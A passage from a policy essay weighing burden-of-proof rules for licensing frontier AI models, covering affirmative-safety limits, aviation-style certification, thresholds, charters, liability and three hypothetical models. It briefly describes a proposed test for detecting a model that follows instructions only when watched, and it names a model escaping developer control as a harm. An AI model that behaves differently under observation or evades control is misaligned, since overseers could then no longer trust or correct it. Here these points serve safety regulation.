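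His comparison doesn't specify a standard of proof. The FDA approves many drugs that harm some patients, because it weighs the harm against the benefit. Hinton came closer to that standard in an interview published on November 3, when he proposed an international authority that would compare a model's expected benefits with its possible damage before release, according to Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls*.

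Five weeks before the podcast, David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, had argued the opposite at a G20 meeting, calling an "FDA for AI" a "disaster" that the United States would oppose, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026).

### The case for the developer's burden

The argument for making developers prove safety has four premises:

1. The developer knows the most about its model and can produce evidence more cheaply than anyone else.
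2. People who neither make nor use the model may bear much of the harm.
3. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
4. Other hazardous industries already have to show that their products are safe.

None of these says how much proof is enough. Two proposals from 2024 give different answers.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that a regulator list the risks and set a maximum probability for each. The developer would then have to show that it keeps every risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons or loss of control. The evidence could come from the model's outputs, its internal workings, its training, and the company's security and emergency planning. In one suggested test, the developer passes if its tools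 can distinguish between two models that give identical answers, one of which follows instructions only when it thinks someone is watching.

The limits don't specify a period. If 30 models a year each carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of a biological disaster, the combined risk would be about 1 in 3,300 per year.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for new types of aircraft to AI. A developer that plans to use more than a certain amount of computation would need permission before it starts training. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The regulator would then check the results and, if the model meets every requirement, issue a document that sets the conditions of use.

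Wasil and his colleagues would regulate the chance of a disaster, which is what the public cares about, but no test can measure a chance of 1 in 100,000. Under Salvador's scheme, the developer can at least tell when it has met the requirements. But the model's safety then depends on how complete the list is, and Salvador considers writing a complete list one of the main obstacles.

### Objections and replies

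The developer's knowledge is little help if the evidence doesn't exist. No number of successful tests can prove that a general-purpose model will never do something dangerous, so a law that literally required proof of safety would ban new models. In practice, officials might avoid a ban by accepting very long documentation instead, or proof of some narrow claim that has little to do with safety.

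Supporters can reply that no industry has to prove that accidents are impossible. Wasil and his colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators want reactor designs to show an expected rate of core damage below one in 10,000 years. But engineers calculate that rate from how pumps, valves and power supplies can fail, and a language model has no comparable list of parts. Even the reactor calculations deserve some caution, because at least five commercial reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although these were older designs.

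I therefore expect a limit of 1 in 100,000 to work as a ban for now, unless officials accept numbers that nobody can check. A large enough trial could show with 95% confidence that a model does not double a novice's chance of making a virus, so requiring that would not be a ban. Developers can therefore still bear the burden of proof, even though the objection rules out an extreme standard.

Whether a company can afford to produce evidence also depends on its size. Most start-ups could not afford Hinton's billion dollars. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the analyst Alan al-Qareh argues that only the largest companies could pay for compliance and that they would end up controlling the market. A law can exempt small developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed framework covers only companies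 that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would protect most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that turned someone else's model into a dangerous one.

The premise about bystanders applies to benefits too. If a regulator delays a model that finds security flaws, a hospital that has never heard of the model may stay vulnerable for longer. Al-Qareh adds that a drug takes about ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in six months, so a review that lasted years would approve only obsolete models. The reply is that people can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, whereas a victim of a serious attack has no substitute. This reply is convincing if the review takes a few weeks, but much less so if it takes several years.

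The objection to the premise about irreversible harm is that an American rule does not bind foreign developers. If a rival abroad publishes an equally dangerous model six months later, refusing to approve the American one only postpones the harm. The delay may still help, because companies can use the six months to fix security flaws. The United States could also require approval for any model sold there, as it does for foreign drugs, but people could still download weights published abroad.

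Carpenter and Ezell give some reason to hope that other countries would follow. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, and it was Europe that tightened its rules. But this took decades. A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a model that one country approves can help someone attack another country.

Other industries offer established precedents. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues note that the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Salvador cites American commercial aviation, which he says had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. This figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in an aircraft type the FAA had certified.

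Critics worry more about how officials would use the power to refuse approval. Londoño argues that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and would be especially tempted to because AI models produce speech. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 makes this worry reasonable, but it happened without a licensing law. Londoño concedes that regulators under a formal regime would at least give public reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress, though he still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed.

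In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think American courts would probably let the government require approval before release, even if they treated models as protected speech. Congress would have to pass a new law first, and they worry that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. The Constitution might also affect who bears the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden on the censor. Later cases relaxed this for some business licences. If courts applied *Freedman* to AI, the government might have to justify each refusal before a judge, even if the law made the developer prove safety to the agency.

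### The case for release unless the government shows danger

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the case against licensing in 2023, in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. Their argument, combined with those of Sacks and Londoño, also has four premises:

1. No single agency could know enough about every use of AI.
2. AI changes too quickly for approval in advance.
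3. Existing laws already cover much of the harm.
4. An approval agency would end up serving large companies or politicians.

Thierer and Chilson point out that the United States has never had a regulator for computers or software in general. The risks of AI in policing have little in common with the risks in music, and the agencies that understand each field already exist. This is a good argument against an agency that approves every algorithm, but a weaker one against an agency that tests the largest models for a few dangerous abilities. An ability such as helping someone make a virus doesn't belong to any one industry, so a transport regulator, for example, would have no reason to test for it.

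Sacks compared the speed of an AI regulator to that of the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans famously queue for driving licences. He said companies now introduce new models every two months. Suppose six developers each submit a model that often, for a total of 36 a year, and the agency can review only 24. After one year, 12 models are waiting and a new applicant faces a delay of about six months. After two years, the delay is a full year. If the agency could review 40 models a year, no lasting queue would form. A queue is therefore a real risk, but it depends on how many reviewers the agency has and how many models the law covers. The FDA solved a similar problem by charging companies fees.

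Thierer and Chilson raise a stronger version of this objection. Companies update their systems weekly or even daily, and many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. A regulator could exempt minor updates, but the artificial hips described earlier show how a series of small changes can add up to an untested product.

Sacks also listed laws that already apply to AI, including those on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products. He argued that governments could regulate a product once it had succeeded and they understood its effects better. Most technology has developed this way, and the approach works when early harms are small enough to learn from, but not when the first harm kills thousands of people. Existing law also usually makes the victim prove what caused the harm, even though the developer holds the records. Sacks was open to more disclosure and audits, which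 would help victims do this.

Thierer and Chilson expect the agency and the established companies to share an interest in avoiding disruption. They noted how friendly senators were with OpenAI's Sam Altman when he called for regulation in 2023. But politics can also intrude when release is the default, as it did when export controls were used against Fable. Londoño wants Congress to create a regime with clear limits that applies only to significant risks, and many supporters of licensing agree with him that written limits are needed.

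If the government has to prove that a system is dangerous and the developer runs the tests, the developer has a reason not to look very hard for dangers. This is the biggest weakness of the rule, and its defenders rarely discuss it.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 whether AI had the features that make approval regulation work for drugs. Four of those features matter most here, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to the events of 2025 and 2026.

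| Condition | Frontier AI in 2024 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | Not met: anyone with the weights could alter a model, and it was unclear when it became a new product | Partly met: companies assess named versions, but sell one model with different safeguards |
| Measurable risk | Not met: catastrophic risk had no established indicators | Partly met for some abilities, such as hacking, but not for the chance of disaster |
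| Observable testing | Mostly not met: developers shared little, and inconsistently | Partly met: outsiders see more, but in the United States mostly by invitation |
| Enforceable rules | Partly met: few companies could afford the largest models, but rivals abroad were out of reach | Mostly met for large companies' hosted models, not for published weights or foreign developers |

An AI product is harder to define than a drug. One underlying model can become two products, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator would have to approve a combination of model, safeguards and users, and a change to any of them could require a new decision.

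Measurement has improved most for abilities that testers can observe directly. OpenAI could test whether Astra exploited unknown security flaws, but nobody can test in the same way how likely someone is to use it for a catastrophic attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists getting developers to apply consistent criteria for acceptable risk, so that outsiders can compare them, as an unsolved problem.

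Carpenter and Ezell use banking as a comparison for observability. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The outside assessors at OpenAI are a welcome start, but they come from only four organizations, and OpenAI invited them. The European Commission has stronger powers because it can evaluate a model itself.

A regulator's ability to enforce its decisions has probably changed the most. Fable's shutdown showed that the government could get a large American company to switch off a hosted model. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that officials could detect large training runs by the computing power the runs need. This would not help with a small company that modifies weights it has downloaded.

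When evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. If nobody can measure a risk, a rule that makes developers prove safety blocks every model, and a rule that makes the government prove danger lets every model through. Hidden test results are a bigger problem when the government has the burden, because a company can then release its model by withholding the evidence needed to stop it. A company that has to prove safety cannot get approval if it hides its results.

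Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the obstacles in 2024 were serious but not necessarily permanent, since American drug law also took decades to develop. They also acknowledge the problem with learning gradually, since the worst AI risks could cause hard-to-repair damage before the rules are ready.

### Moving the burden at a threshold

Most current proposals fall between the two rules. One kind requires a developer to show that release is safe only if its model reaches a threshold.

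The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on November 10, is close to this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release a model. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without them.

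The bill thus brings back the 1938 drug rule, under which a drug was approved if the regulator did not object in time. The deadline addresses Sacks's worry about queues, but 60 days is as long as the gap he described between new models, so a company under review could always be one version behind.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes tightening the rule in steps. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that the run was safe, and perhaps eventually need permission, as they do for rocket launches. The paper argues that this would add little work because companies already assess the risks. That holds for sharing an assessment, but waiting for permission could be expensive.

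Every threshold also requires a rule about who must prove whether a model has reached it. If the government must prove that it has, a developer can hide the fact by testing badly. If the developer must prove that it hasn't, every developer needs a serious testing program. A threshold based on computation avoids this problem because computation is easy to measure, but computation is a poor guide to danger.

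*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that thresholds also give little guidance on who should get access to a powerful model. It suggests using the same tests to decide which groups of users get which levels of capability.

### Raising the standard with the severity of harm

Wasil and his colleagues suggest the strictest limits for the worst harms, which follows the logic of the cost rule. If we treated their limits as the chances of a bad outcome that the rule tolerates, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would imply that a false approval is 999 times as bad as a false denial, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 would imply that it is 99,999 times as bad.

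A regulator would still have to decide which harms are worst. In their example, an unprecedented concentration of power gets the looser limit of 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks a dictatorship supported by AI could last for centuries might give that harm the strictest limit.

A severity threshold can also limit the government's power. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only if the model could soon cause a foreseeable disaster, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge for an order. This requirement would prevent another order like the one against Fable, which Commerce issued without going to court.

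Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to block. The threshold may also be difficult to meet. Baker Botts notes that the incidents the leading companies have disclosed caused neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths. The draft's threshold concerns future risk, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but it would have to persuade a judge without a past incident on that scale to cite.

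### Burdens on companies

A regulator can avoid defining the product by approving the company instead. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, is modeled on how the government licenses national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

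This makes good use of what a regulator can observe, such as a company's security, staffing and record of honesty. It also gives the company something to lose. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well toward the FDA because their profits depend on drugs they have yet to submit.

But a good company can still build a dangerous model, which is presumably why Jayapal's plan also requires approval for high-risk systems. A vote in Congress on each large company would encourage members to reward friends and punish enemies. The Ban Superintelligence Act raises a similar concern. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new department would issue permits for "advanced" AI work, and its secretary would have total authority to define "advanced".

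### Liability without a gate

Al-Qareh would let companies release their models but make them pay for any harm the models cause and buy insurance against it. Independent insurers would assess each model and charge more for riskier ones. These premiums would replace an official's yes-or-no decision on a licence, and a start-up with a harmless product might pay very little.

An insurer, like a regulator, needs to measure the risk. For common harms, such as bad financial advice, it could soon use records of past claims. For a catastrophe, it would have to guess the premium or refuse coverage.

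A law could also shift the burden of proof in court, for example by presuming that a developer was careless unless it had a current safety case reviewed by an outsider. Developers would then have to produce evidence, but nobody could delay a release. Liability and approval can also coexist. Drug companies face both, and Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block models.

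### Three hypothetical models

The choice of rule matters most when the rules disagree about the same model. Here are three invented examples.

| | Small open-weight model | Hosted general model | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Start-up without a charter | Large company with a charter | Large company with a charter |
| Access | Anyone can download it | Hosted service | Hosted service |
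| Computation used in training | Below the legal threshold | Above it | Below it, because the company specialized a smaller model |
| Serious hacking ability | No | No | Yes |
| Chance that release is acceptable | 97%, judging from similar models | 90%, from the developer's tests | 80%, from the developer's tests |
| Loss from a false approval, relative to a false denial | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

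The start-up's ratio is low because similar weights are already public, so its model would add little danger. Under the cost rule, the first two models need an 80% chance of being acceptable, and the cyber model needs 91%.

| Rule | Small open-weight model | Hosted general model | Cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show 95%, using its own tests | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Government must show that danger is more likely than not | Release | Release | Release |
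| Developer must show 95%, but only above the computation threshold | Release | Refuse | Release |
| Developer must show 95%, but only if the model has serious hacking ability | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Standard follows the cost ratio | Release | Release | Refuse |
| Company needs a charter, with no review of models | Refuse | Release | Release |
| Liability only | Release | Release | Release |

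Each of the two simplest rules gives the same result for all three models. Under the strict developer's burden, even the small model is refused. It is very probably harmless, but the start-up has no tests of its own to submit. Even the cyber model is released under the government's burden, because a 20% chance of danger is not "more likely than not".

The computation threshold and the charter both make the wrong distinction because they measure something that is easy to observe but only loosely related to the harm. The threshold blocks the general model and allows the cyber model, while the charter blocks the least dangerous of the three models and allows the other two.

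To see why liability fails for the cyber model, suppose there is a 2% chance that its release leads to an attack that does $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can pay at most that much, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would release the model for an expected profit of $3 billion, although the public would probably be better off without it. Compulsory insurance would help only if someone was willing to insure the other $450 billion.

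The hacking threshold and the cost-based standard agree on all three models, but they could disagree if the numbers were different. If the general model were only 75% likely to be acceptable because it might help someone make a virus, it would fail the cost-based standard. It would still pass the hacking threshold, which doesn't test for that danger. If no similar weights were public, the start-up's decision would be much harder to defend. At a ratio of 50 to 1, its model would need a 98% chance of being acceptable, so 97% would no longer be enough.

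I think the best rule combines these two. Tests for several dangerous abilities, not just hacking, would determine which models need a review, and the cost of error would set the standard of proof. If a model reached a threshold, the developer would have to produce the evidence and persuade the regulator that it was safe; otherwise, the government would have to show that it was dangerous. Large developers would still have to run basic tests on every new model and report the results, so that regulators would know which models had reached a threshold.

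Even if the cyber model were refused general release, its developer could still offer it to vetted security teams. Limiting access this way might raise the chance that release was acceptable from 80% to 98%, above the required 91%. One of those teams could then help the hospital with its security flaw while the developer gathered evidence for a wider release.
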